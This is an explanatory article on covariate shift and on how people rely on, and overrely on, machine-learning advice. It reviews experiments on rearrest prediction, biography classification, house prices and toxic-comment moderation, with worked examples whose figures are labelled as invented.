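# Human overreliance on machine-learning models when inputs differ from the training data

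## What do covariate shift and overreliance mean?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past examples to predict an answer, given a description of a case. Often a person makes the decision, using the model's prediction only as advice. Models tend to make more mistakes on cases unlike the examples they learned from, and people sometimes follow advice they should reject. Researchers have begun to ask whether people are more likely to follow a model's advice on the cases where it is least accurate.

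Take a defendant waiting for trial. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, built a model that predicts whether someone released before trial will break the terms of release, by getting arrested again or by failing to appear in court. It works from seven facts about each person: gender, age, race, type of offence, and the record of earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates. The researchers trained it on US defendants aged 25 or over and on nobody younger. Now suppose a judge consults the model about a 20-year-old. The arithmetic runs just as it would for a 40-year-old and a prediction comes out, although the training data held no one of that age. In tests the model was about ten percentage points less accurate on defendants under 25 than on older ones. (Liu and colleagues chose the age cut-off to make that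 gap wide, so ten points is no guide to what a typical change of population costs.)

### Covariate shift

Call the input x (here, the seven facts) and the correct answer y (here, whether the defendant breaks the terms). P(x) then describes how often each kind of input turns up, and P(y|x) how likely each answer is for a given input. Covariate shift means that the inputs change between training and use while the relation between input and answer stays the same:

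P_train(x) ≠ P_use(x), but P_train(y|x) = P_use(y|x).

In statistics, a covariate is an input variable. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) credits the term "covariate shift" to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the rule for the right answer hasn't changed, but the pictures look very different. Inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data are "in distribution", and inputs drawn from a different one are "out of distribution". For the court's model, the 40-year-old is in distribution and the 20-year-old is out of distribution.

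Covariate shift is distinct from label shift and concept shift. Under label shift, the mix of answers, P(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(x|y), stays the same. For example, an epidemic might bring in more flu patients with the same flu symptoms as before. Under concept shift, the relation between inputs and answers, P(y|x), changes, as it would if courts began to excuse a first missed hearing.

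Researchers have used these terms less consistently than the definitions above suggest. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) reviewed how the terms had been used and found one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(y|x), which most authors hold fixed. They also tie the choice of term to cause and effect. In their account, covariate shift applies to problems where the inputs cause the answer, and label shift applies to problems like diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms.

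Most real changes alter the inputs, the answers and the relation between the two all at once, according to Groh (2022) in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*. The test in the court example is mostly, though not strictly, one of covariate shift. Splitting defendants by age doesn't change P(y|x), because age is one of the model's inputs. But Liu and colleagues also balanced the numbers of violators and non-violators in each age band of the test set, so that guessing would score 50%, and selecting cases by their outcome changes how likely a violation is for a given record.

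### Why a model can fail when the relation has not changed

Covariate shift does not necessarily do harm. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. If a smoking ban changes how many people smoke, the risk for a person with given habits stays the same, apart from the effect of passive smoking. A model that captured the relation between smoking and cancer correctly before the ban will therefore still be correct after it.

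The trouble is that few models have the relation right everywhere. They have it approximately right where the training data lay. A small example shows how much can hide behind that difference. Suppose the truth is y = x², and the only model on offer is a straight line. Fit the line by least squares, the method that makes the average squared error as small as possible, to inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The result is

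y = x − 1/6.

Inside the training range, the line approximates the curve fairly well. Its largest error is 1/6, at both ends, where it is too low, and in the middle it is too high by 1/12. At x = 2 the rule is still y = x², so the true value is 4, but the line predicts 1.83. That error of 2.17 is thirteen times the largest error in the training range.

Testing the line on new inputs between 0 and 1 would have revealed no problem. This matters for experiments with people because researchers usually test a model by splitting one dataset at random into training and test sets, which then follow the same distribution. Liu and colleagues describe this as a best-case scenario for the model, which is why they tested on younger defendants.

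If a new line is fitted to inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, least squares gives y = 3x − 13/6, which predicts 3.83 at x = 2 and misses by only 1/6. Each line is the best straight-line fit for its own stretch of the curve. Statisticians call a model "misspecified" when it cannot represent the true relationship, and the best fit for such a model depends on where the inputs lie. Shimodaira's remedy, which Gogolashvili and colleagues extend to more flexible models, is importance weighting. It weights each training example in proportion to P_use(x)/P_train(x), so that examples resembling the new inputs have more influence on the fit. This requires some training examples of the new kind. If there are none beyond x = 1, or none under 25, the ratio has a zero in its denominator and there are no examples to weight.

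The problem can disappear if the model can take a better set of shapes. A model that can be any parabola, fitted to exact data between 0 and 1, recovers y = x², which is as accurate at 2 as at 0.5. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves more generally, for a large set of problems, that when the truth is among the shapes the model can take, ordinary fitting on the training data alone finds the best predictor for the shifted inputs, given enough data. Very large models come closer to meeting this condition because they can take so many shapes, and Gogolashvili and colleagues think this is why they often handle covariate shift better. How much accuracy is lost out of distribution therefore depends partly on the model. Liu and colleagues used linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, because they are easy to explain to participants,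 but a drop in accuracy measured on those may not carry over to more flexible models.

Accuracy can also fall when a model fits well, if the new cases are harder to predict. In one example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the training inputs cluster around −2 and 2 and the later inputs around −1 and 1, while the answer changes from "no" to "yes" in a narrow band around zero. The answer is almost certain at x = 2, but at x = 0.2 the chance of a "yes" is 73%, so even a perfect model would be wrong there about one time in four. More of the later inputs fall in that band. Similarly, young defendants' behaviour may be harder to predict, for a judge as well as for a model. The ten-point drop alone does not show whether this or a bad fit is the cause.

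### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Reliance is how far the model's advice moves a person's final decision. It is a behaviour, unlike trust, which is an attitude; a clerk may distrust a system and still follow its advice to save time. Experimenters usually measure reliance by asking people to answer a question, showing them the model's advice, and then letting them answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

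Three measures are in common use. *Agreement* is the share of all cases in which the person's final answer equals the model's. The *switch fraction* looks only at cases where the person at first disagreed with the model, and is the share of those in which the person changed to the model's answer. Both appear in this form in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on how people's view of their own competence affects their use of advice. For numerical answers, such as a risk in per cent, there is a graded measure, the *weight of advice*:

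weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|.

Someone who first puts a defendant's risk at 40%, sees the model's estimate of 80% and settles on 50% has moved 10 of a possible 40 points, a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the model's. The measure is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice. The formula also drops the sign, so a person who reacts against the advice and goes from 40% down to 30% scores 0.25 as well.

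Agreement is the easiest of these measures to collect, because it needs no first answer, but it is also the easiest to misread. Suppose a person answers a hundred yes-or-no questions without seeing a model's answers. If the person is right 70% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 56 questions (0.7 × 0.8) and both wrong on 6 (0.3 × 0.2). They will agree on 62 questions even though the model had no influence on the person. For this reason, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, exclude every case in which the person's first answer already matches the advice, since nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model or just thought the same. The switch fraction therefore misses cases in which advice makes a person more certain of a hesitant first answer.

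### Counting overreliance and underreliance

Once the correct answers are known, each piece of advice belongs to one of four categories. "Follows" means only that the person's final answer matches the advice.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows it | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| Person does not follow it | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Liu and colleagues use the same grid but call the two kinds of error "overtrust" and "undertrust". Filling in the boxes is simple. Turning them into a rate is less so, and the choice matters a good deal when the aim is to compare familiar cases with unfamiliar ones. Let the 70% judge be a person and the 80% judge a model, and suppose the person switches to the model's answer in half of all disagreements, no matter who is right, and never abandons an answer that the model shares. Then let the model's accuracy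 fall to 60% on unfamiliar cases and keep everything else as it was. (People may well do worse on unfamiliar cases too; holding them at 70% just keeps the sums readable.)

| Out of 100 cases (invented figures) | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Model's advice is right | 80 | 60 |
| Person's first answer is right | 70 | 70 |
| Person and model disagree at first | 38 | 46 |
| Person switches to the model's answer | 19 | 23 |
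| Final answer equals the advice | 81 | 77 |
| Final answer follows wrong advice | 13 | 26 |
| Final answer is right | 75 | 65 |

The person treats the advice the same way in both columns, with a switch fraction of 50%. But agreement falls from 81 to 77, which looks like growing caution, and the number of wrong answers followed doubles from 13 to 26, which looks like growing overreliance. As a share of the wrong advice given, the number followed stays at 65% (13 out of 20 and 26 out of 40). An experimenter could report any of these figures in good faith. Liu and colleagues measured agreement in their rearrest experiment, so a difference between age groups there does not by itself show that the advice had more or less influence.

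The grid counts as overreliance all 13 familiar cases in which the person ended up with the model's wrong answer, including 6 in which the person had the same wrong answer to begin with. A stricter method, which von Felten and colleagues take from earlier work by Max Schemmer and others, counts only the 7 cases in which the person started out right and wrong advice changed their mind. This method yields two rates. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched when they were wrong and the advice was right (12 times out of 24 here), and *relative self-reliance* is how often they kept their answer when they were right and the advice was wrong (7 out of 14). Researchers have not settled on one method. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the looser method and ten used the stricter one.

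The bottom row of the table introduces another standard, *complementary performance*, which means that a person and a model together do better than either would alone. On the familiar cases the pair scores 75, which is better than the person's 70 but below the model's 80, so it doesn't meet this standard. This is the usual result, and Liu and colleagues cite many studies in which advice improved people's decisions but the team seldom beat the model. Someone who picked the right side in every disagreement would score 94, missing only the 6 cases where both were wrong. But to score above 80, the person needs some hint, beyond the two answers, about which of them is right in a given case. A defendant's age could be such a hint for a judge who knew what the training data had left out.

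### One wrong answer, or too much weight on average

"Overreliance" can mean relying on a system beyond its warranted capabilities or accepting its incorrect outputs. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a single definition, but either can occur without the other.

Accepting a wrong answer is different from relying on a model more than its accuracy warrants. The first happens in a single case and is revealed in hindsight. A person who always follows a model that is right 95% of the time will accept a wrong answer in one case out of twenty. If nothing in those cases indicated the error, and the person would have done worse alone, it is hard to say what they should have done differently. Relying on a model too much is a habit, and a person can have it even in cases where the model is right. For example,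 someone who is right 70% of the time relies too much on a model that is right 60% of the time if they let it make every decision and have no hint about which of them is right in a given case.

Judging a person's habit of relying on a model requires a standard for how well they could have done, not just a count of mistakes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines that standard as the best performance possible using the information in both the person's own prediction and the model's advice. The baseline is the performance of the person alone or the model alone. The calculation requires a prediction the person made before seeing the advice, which is another reason to ask for a first answer.

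The judge with the 20-year-old might overrely on the model in either sense. If the judge follows a prediction that turns out false, that is overreliance on a single answer, even if the judge couldn't have known. If the judge gives the prediction as much weight as one for a 40-year-old, although predictions for 20-year-olds are ten points less accurate, that may be too much even when the prediction comes true. Whether it is depends on how far the judge's own accuracy drops for defendants that young.

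## Do people rely on a model more when a case is unlike its training data?

In an experiment on covariate shift, reported in *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) found that people relied on a machine-learning model more when cases were out of distribution, even though it performed worse there. A judge who behaved similarly would rely on the model more for the 20-year-old than for the 40-year-old.

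In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) call it surprising that people rely on a model more when a case is unlike its training data. Anyone who knew what data the model had learned from, and knew that models do worse on other data, would presumably rely on it less in such cases. They say that researchers studying people and AI together had rarely looked at distribution shift, and name two exceptions: a study by Chiang and Yin, and one by Liu and colleagues that two of their own team had worked on.

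### Relying more and relying too much

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) put the result more strongly in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, writing that people "tend to over-rely on algorithmic tools" when the data are out of distribution. This is a different claim, because people could rely on a model more in those cases than in others without relying on it more than they should.

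Relying more on a model and overrelying on it can each happen without the other. A judge who gives equal weight to a prediction for a familiar case and a weaker one for an unfamiliar case may overrely on the weaker one without relying on it more. Someone pricing houses with a model's help might move 40% of the way to the model's estimate on familiar houses and 60% on unfamiliar ones. They may be right to rely on it more for the unfamiliar houses if their own guesses there are very poor. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention the finding while arguing that a human may be better placed to add value on out-of-distribution cases. If so, extra reliance would be a mistake, but that depends on how well people do alone. Lai, Carton and colleagues assume less in their wording.

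*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) focuses more on what users know about a model's accuracy. Accuracy is measured on a test set chosen in advance, so when a user is told that a model is 85% accurate, that figure may be correct for the test set but not for the user's own cases.

These brief descriptions of the 2021 result give its direction but not its size, and they leave out Chiang and Yin's explanation. People's confidence in their own judgment may be one factor. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who get little feedback on a model's accuracy decide how much to rely on it partly by whether it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about.

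Chiang and Yin also proposed interventions to counter the effect, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues. The interventions are classed by He and colleagues as attempts to improve people's "AI literacy" rather than, for example, to explain individual predictions. Neither description includes a result, so the evidence that people rely more on a model when inputs differ from its training data is stronger than any evidence that these interventions prevented that.

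### Short lessons for laypeople

Chiang and Yin studied lessons in machine-learning literacy in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions* (2022), using the task of predicting house prices. These lessons are among what He and colleagues call "user tutorials", which teach people about a system they are going to use. Le, Miller and colleagues used a version of the task in *Towards the New XAI* (2024) and credit the 2022 paper with the reasons for choosing it. Machine-learning models already help people value property, and laypeople may have to estimate a house price in ordinary life, so they can be expected to know enough to make their own prediction and decide whether to follow a model's.

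He and colleagues mention the tutorials as a remedy that others have proposed, but do not say whether they worked. Less reliance on a model when inputs differ from its training data would not be enough to show that a tutorial worked, because the tutorial might have made people rely less on the model everywhere. He and colleagues found a similar result with their own training. Their 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and those who had first practised finding faults in the model's advice relied on it less afterwards, but not more appropriately.

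An example with invented figures shows why this matters. As before, suppose a person working alone is right 70% of the time, and the model is right on 80% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, with mistakes independent of the person's. Without a lesson, the person switches to the model's answer in half of all disagreements. One lesson halves that rate on all cases, and a different lesson halves it only on unfamiliar ones.

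| Correct final answers out of 100 (invented figures) | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 75 | 65 |
| Lesson that halves switching everywhere | 72.5 | 67.5 |
| Lesson that halves switching on unfamiliar cases only | 75 | 67.5 |

An experimenter who tested only unfamiliar cases could not tell the two lessons apart, because both raise the score on those cases from 65 to 67.5. If half of the test cases were unfamiliar, the first lesson would seem to have no effect, because its gain and loss would cancel out. If only one in ten cases in actual use were unfamiliar, the first lesson would lower the overall score from 74 to 72, while the second would raise it to 74.25. A fair test of a literacy lesson therefore has to report reliance and accuracy separately for familiar and unfamiliar cases, along with how common each kind is where people will use the model.

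### Did the advice move people, or did they agree anyway?

The full titles of both papers by Chiang and Yin contain the word "reliance", but the word alone does not show which measure they used. Yin may have had in mind a measure from an earlier study. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) recorded how often laypeople revised their own predictions to match the model's. Coincidence might explain the 2021 result if it rests on agreement with the model, but not if it rests on a count of revisions like this.

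The amount of agreement that coincidence could explain depends on whether the person and the model make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are unrelated, the person and model in the example agree on 62 of 100 familiar questions before the person sees the model's advice. On unfamiliar questions, where the model is right only 60% of the time, they agree on 54 of 100. Coincidence alone would then make agreement fall on unfamiliar questions, so a rise would be more striking.

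But a person's mistakes are often related to the model's. Both may assume that a small house is cheap and miss that it stands in an expensive district. Suppose the person errs only on questions the model also gets wrong, and always gives the same wrong answer as the model. They will then agree on 90 of the 100 unfamiliar questions, 60 where both are right and 30 where both are wrong. Agreement has risen from 62 to 90 without the model influencing anyone.

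Le and colleagues' experiment suggests that people can give a model's wrong answer without relying on its prediction. Participants judged whether houses in Ames, Iowa, would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group of 102 people saw the model's prediction along with the evidence for and against it. When the model was wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 74% of the time on average. A second group, of 99 people, saw the evidence but not the prediction, and did not know which price band the evidence was about. They still gave the model's wrong answer 54% of the time. Le and colleagues report both figures as "over-reliance". The evidence may have steered some people in the second group towards the model's answer, but they cannot have been deferring to a prediction they never saw.

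A better design records each person's answer before and after they see the model's help. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses such data, also on houses in Ames, from an earlier experiment by Guo and others. Each of the 437 participants estimated the prices of 12 houses alone and then revised the estimates after seeing AI assistance, which gives 5,244 pairs of answers. Researchers could repeat Chiang and Yin's test this way, using a model trained without houses of a certain kind, and compare how much people revised their estimates for those houses and for the rest.

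Le and colleagues note that people who commit to an answer before they see the advice tend to overrely less on wrong advice. Asking for a first answer may therefore make people look more independent than they would be in an office where the model's prediction is already on the screen. This effect should matter less for the comparison between familiar and unfamiliar cases, as long as people answer first on both.

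### Did people know that the cases were unusual?

To recognise that a case is out of distribution, a person has to know what the training data covered. To respond sensibly, they also have to know that models tend to perform worse outside that range. A general lesson about machine learning can teach them the second point, but they still can't tell from a list of a house's features whether the training data included many similar houses.

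People also can't tell whether a case is unlike the training data by whether it seems unusual to them. Judges see plenty of 20-year-olds, but Liu and colleagues left them out of their model's training data. Conversely, a mansion may seem unusual to a participant who has never priced one, even if the model was trained on hundreds.

The meaning of the 2021 result depends on whether people knew that the cases were unlike the model's training data. If they didn't know, they weren't ignoring a warning sign and may simply have accepted the model's help because they found those cases harder. If they did know and still relied on the model more, they misunderstood what models are good at. The descriptions by Lai, Carton and colleagues and by De-Arteaga and colleagues fit both interpretations, but the remedies differ. In the first case people need information about the particular model, and in the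 second they need to learn how models work.

Professionals may also not know what information a model has. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) cites interviews with staff who were unsure of this when they used a model to help screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. Knowing what information a model lacks may not be enough to improve people's accuracy, either. In the paper's own experiment, which had 664 participants and again used house prices, reminders of the information the model lacked changed how people combined its predictions with their own judgement but did not make them more accurate.

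### How far does the result reach?

The 2021 and 2022 papers come from the same two researchers, and at least the 2022 paper is about laypeople guessing house prices. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed more than 80 papers on people making decisions with AI and warn against generalising from single tasks. Tasks differ in, among other things, the risk involved and the expertise required. A bad guess about a house price in an online experiment has little consequence, and the guesser needs no training, whereas a bail decision has serious consequences and requires training.

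*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that participants' predictions in one house-price experiment have no effect on what the houses sell for. The experiment's findings may therefore carry over to tasks like estimating the nutrients in a meal, but less well to tasks where the decision affects the outcome. For instance, a judge who keeps a defendant in jail will never find out whether that person would have come back to court.

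Experts' past decisions can create gaps in a model's training data. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe how this happens when experts always make the choice that hides the outcome for some group of cases. If hotline staff never refer a certain type of call for investigation, nobody learns how an investigation would have ended, and a model trained on investigated calls has no examples of that type. Such calls are out of distribution for the model, but the staff may be experienced and confident in judging them, since De-Arteaga and colleagues say that these gaps can easily arise where experts assess cases with confidence. A layperson judging a house unlike those in the training data may have no such experience. If people rely on a model because they feel unsure, the effect Chiang and Yin found could be smaller or even reversed among professionals whose own decisions created the gap.

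The result does not hold for every task given to laypeople, either. Liu and colleagues found evidence of the opposite in rearrest prediction, though they measured agreement with the model.

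## Does the effect hold across tasks?

Liu and colleagues ran the same experiment on three datasets, and the effect was not consistent. In the two datasets about criminal defendants, participants agreed with the model about ten percentage points less often on out-of-distribution cases. In the third, where they guessed a person's profession, they agreed with the model slightly more often on out-of-distribution cases.

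The first dataset, ICPSR, is the source of the court example and covers 40,551 US defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009. COMPAS covers 7,214 defendants and asks whether each reoffended within two years. BIOS holds 205,360 biographies from the web, and the reader has to say whether the person is a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. (The researchers chose those five because a classifier often confused them.)

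For each dataset, the researchers trained a linear classifier on one part of the data and excluded another part from training: defendants under 25 in ICPSR, defendants under 26 in COMPAS, and biographies shorter than 281 characters in BIOS. They recruited 1,296 people per dataset through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After a few practice examples, each person judged 20 test cases, ten in distribution and ten out of distribution.

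The participants were split into six groups of 216. One group never saw the model's predictions. Two groups saw predictions and explanations during practice, then judged the test cases without either. The other three saw predictions and explanations throughout. The interface apparently did not mark which cases were unlike the training data, since Liu and colleagues list such marking as an idea for future designs.

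### How people and models did alone

The table compares the model with people who judged the same cases without its help. Random guessing would score 50% on the first two tasks and 20% on BIOS.

| Accuracy alone (%) | People, in distribution | Model, in distribution | People, out of distribution | Model, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| COMPAS | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
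| BIOS | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

Both people and models were less accurate on the young defendants, but the models' accuracy fell more, leaving them about level with people and not far above guessing. On the short biographies, the model got worse and people improved by about five points, though the model was still eight points ahead.

The researchers chose the other two splits, like the one in ICPSR, to make the model's accuracy gap wide, so they could see whether people behave differently when a model is clearly worse. They had tried splitting ICPSR by gender but dropped that split because it changed the model's accuracy by only one point. They then drew the test cases at random five times and kept the draw with the widest gap.

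### Agreement also fell among people who saw no advice

*Empowering Humans with Machines* (Liu, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment, gives the level of agreement for each ICPSR group. "Static" explanations are coloured highlights that show which facts raised or lowered the prediction. "Interactive" explanations also let the user change the facts and see how the prediction changes.

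| Practice / test cases (ICPSR) | Agreement in distribution (%) | Agreement out of distribution (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model / no model | 78.3 | 70.9 | −7.4 |
| Static / no model | 83.5 | 73.9 | −9.6 |
| Static / static | 85.9 | 78.0 | −7.9 |
| Interactive / no model | 84.1 | 73.7 | −10.4 |
| Interactive / static | 86.7 | 77.7 | −9.0 |
| Interactive / interactive | 87.9 | 79.1 | −8.8 |

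Agreement fell in every row, including the first, where people had never seen one of the model's predictions. Their agreement fell by 7.4 points, nearly as much as in the groups with advice. The average fall was 8.6 points in the three groups that saw predictions at test time and 9.1 in the three that did not. Liu and colleagues take the fall as a sign that people "seem to recognize" that the model is more likely to be wrong about young defendants, but distrust of the model's advice can't explain the fall among people who never received any.

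Comparing groups that had the same practice shows the influence of the advice more clearly. Among people who practised with static explanations, showing the predictions at test time raised agreement from 83.5% to 85.9% on in-distribution cases and from 73.9% to 78.0% on out-of-distribution cases. This removed 15% of the disagreements in distribution (2.4 of 16.5 points) and 16% out of distribution (4.1 of 26.1). Among people who had interactive practice, static advice removed 16% of the disagreements in distribution and 15% out of distribution, while interactive advice removed 24% and 21%.

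These percentages only roughly approximate the switch fraction, because they compare different people. Each agreement figure is also based on only 2,160 judgements, so a difference of a point or two could easily be chance. Still, they don't suggest that people discounted the advice on young defendants. The advice seems to have influenced people about as much on those cases as on the other kind, as in the earlier example with invented figures.

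Agreement fell partly because both people and the model were closer to guessing out of distribution. If their mistakes had been unrelated, their accuracies alone would have produced agreement of 54% in distribution and 51% out of distribution. People working without the model's help agreed with its predictions far more often, 78% and 71% of the time, which means that they and the model were using much the same cues. Both presumably predict that someone who has missed court before will miss it again. They apparently had less in common when judging younger defendants.

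The way the researchers chose the test cases may have contributed to the fall in agreement with the model. They kept the sample with the widest gap in model accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar cases, which favours unfamiliar cases that the model happens to get wrong. Anyone who answers such a case correctly disagrees with the model, whatever they think of its advice.

COMPAS fits this reading, though less firmly. Agreement there fell significantly in all three groups that judged the test cases without the model, but in only one of the three that saw its predictions. If advice had made people warier of the model on unfamiliar cases, one would expect the opposite. (A fall can miss statistical significance by bad luck, so this pattern is a hint and no more.)

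### Agreement with right and with wrong predictions

Liu and colleagues also tested agreement with right and wrong predictions separately. In ICPSR, agreement with wrong predictions was significantly lower out of distribution in all six groups. Agreement with right predictions was lower too, significantly so in every group except the one that never saw the model. In COMPAS, agreement with wrong predictions fell significantly in three groups, and agreement with right predictions did not change significantly in any group.

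For ICPSR, we can calculate the size of these changes from the accuracy and agreement figures in Liu. There are only two possible answers, so when a person and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. The gap between their accuracies therefore shows how often each was right when they disagreed. The results below are accurate to about a percentage point.

| Agreement in ICPSR (%) | In distribution | Out of distribution |
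|---|---|---|
| With right predictions, people who never saw the model | 79 | 74 |
| With wrong predictions, people who never saw the model | 78 | 67 |
| With right predictions, people with static advice throughout | 85 | 81 |
| With wrong predictions, people with static advice throughout | 88 | 75 |

People with advice went along with 88% of the model's wrong predictions about older defendants and 75% of those about younger ones. This 13-point drop is little evidence that they could spot the model's mistakes, because people who had never seen the model gave the same wrong answers 78% and 67% of the time, an 11-point drop.

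The comparison also shows that the advice did harm on unfamiliar cases. Agreement with the model's wrong predictions on those cases was 67% without advice and 75% with it. On familiar cases, it was about ten points higher with advice. Liu and colleagues report that, on unfamiliar cases, each of the three groups with advice agreed with wrong predictions significantly more often than the group without it. Advice also raised agreement with correct predictions, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups in either rearrest task.

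When people disagreed with the model, they were right more often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. People with static advice disagreed with the model on 14 of every 100 familiar cases (older defendants) and were right on 4 of those. On unfamiliar cases (younger defendants), they disagreed on 22 of every 100 and were right on 11. Overriding the model therefore lowered their accuracy on older defendants and made no overall difference on younger ones. The group without the model shows the same change. Its members were right in a third of their disagreements with the model on older defendants and in half on younger ones, as one would expect once people and the model are about equally accurate.

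### Short biographies

The profession task is the only one of the three in which agreement moved in the direction Chiang and Yin reported for reliance. The rise was under four points in every group and usually under two, and was statistically significant only in the group that had static explanations throughout.

Agreement rose only slightly overall, but agreement with right predictions was significantly higher on short biographies in five of the six groups. The overall figure understates this change because it averages right and wrong predictions together, and people matched right ones far more often, by about 20 points in most groups and by as much as 30 to 40 in some groups on the short texts. Suppose people always matched 80% of right predictions and 60% of wrong ones. When the model's accuracy drops from 84% to 77%, overall agreement drops from 77% to 75% because there are fewer right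 predictions to match. People had to match a larger share of the right ones to keep the overall figure level.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a short text leaves readers unsure, so they rely on the model, while a long text makes them confident enough to overrule it even when it is right. This explanation is plausible but has two problems. If true, it would be an example of people relying on a model because an unfamiliar case is hard.

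Unaided readers were significantly more accurate on the short texts than on the long ones (68.4% against 63.5%). They may still have felt less sure with so little to read about each person, but the experiment did not record their confidence in individual answers. The closing survey asked only how many of the 20 answers people thought they and the model had got right. In a pilot study, 15 students who thought aloud as they worked were more confident about professions than about defendants. That difference is between tasks, so it does not show that they felt less sure about short biographies than about long ones.

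The other problem also came up with ICPSR. Agreement with the model's right predictions rose even among people who judged the biographies without the model, and the statistical evidence for the rise is strongest in two of those groups. If people get more professions right on their own, they will also match more of the model's right answers.

Comparing the groups with and without advice doesn't settle whether people relied more on the model for short texts. People who practised with static explanations and then worked alone were 19.6 points less accurate than the model on long biographies and 9.8 points less accurate on short ones. With advice, the gaps were 9.9 and 2.8 points. The advice narrowed the gap by more points on long texts (9.7 against 7.0), which suggests that people didn't rely more on the model for short ones. But it closed a larger share of the gap on short texts (about 70%,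 against half on long texts), which suggests that they did.

### What interactive explanations added

Liu and colleagues had hoped that letting people interact with a model would help them notice its mistakes, particularly on unfamiliar cases. In the interactive version, a user judging a defendant could use a slider to change the defendant's age, or select a different type of offence, and see whether the prediction changed. A user judging a biography could delete words from it.

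Interactive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any task or lead people to follow fewer wrong predictions than static explanations did. In ICPSR, the group with interactive explanations throughout followed the most wrong predictions of the six groups, both in and out of distribution, though not significantly more than the group with static explanations throughout. People still found the interactive explanations more useful in both rearrest tasks.

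The interactive tool may also have drawn attention to the wrong facts. Participants were asked which three facts had influenced them most. In ICPSR, those who had used the tool named age and type of offence more often than the others did, and earlier convictions less often, although earlier convictions predict the outcome better. In COMPAS, they named race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues worry that using the interactive tool strengthens people's existing biases, but they call this finding preliminary.

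A shift in age creates a further difficulty. A user who moves the console's slider to 20 sees what the model would predict for a 20-year-old, but the model's training data included no 20-year-olds. The console shows how the model reaches its prediction, but doesn't help the user judge whether that prediction is reliable at that age.

### Deciding in advance where to trust a model

In all of these tasks, people weighed the model's advice one case at a time. Lai and colleagues instead asked people to decide beforehand where a model should be allowed to act, which they call conditional delegation. They studied content moderation, where there are too many comments for people to check each one.

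In one study, 240 crowdworkers wrote keyword rules for a neural network trained to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia. Half of them wrote rules for other Wikipedia comments (in distribution) and half for comments on the discussion site Reddit (out of distribution). Each rule reported a comment if it contained a chosen word and the model judged it toxic. A quarter of the participants worked without the model, so their rules reported every comment that contained the word. The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic.

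The model was much worse on Reddit. Even when the researchers counted only the predictions it was most certain of, its precision reached just 58%, meaning about two in five of the comments it reported were harmless. On both sites, the model was significantly more precise when restricted by rules whose words people had chosen than when it worked on all comments. Combining people's rules with the model also beat the simpler rules without it on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit. Laypeople could therefore find where a poor model was more precise, but on Reddit they would have done about as well without it.

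Participants' use of one common swear word suggests how the model influenced them. The word is a good sign of an attack on Wikipedia, but people on Reddit also use it in harmless comments. On Wikipedia, between 61% and 70% of participants in the groups with the model chose the word, against 37% of those without. On Reddit, between 55% and 59% chose it with the model and no more than 30% without. Seeing the model's output seems to have pushed people towards the word about as strongly on both sites, although it was a worse choice on Reddit. One group also saw a list of the words that most often drove the model's decisions, and this word was near the top. On Reddit, that group's combined rules were significantly less precise than those of people who had no model.

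Participants also rated how much they trusted the model to identify most of the toxic comments. The average was 3.6 out of 5, with no significant difference between the sites. Each person saw only one site and nobody received accuracy figures, so they had nothing to compare the model with, which may explain why the ratings were similar despite a large drop in the model's quality.

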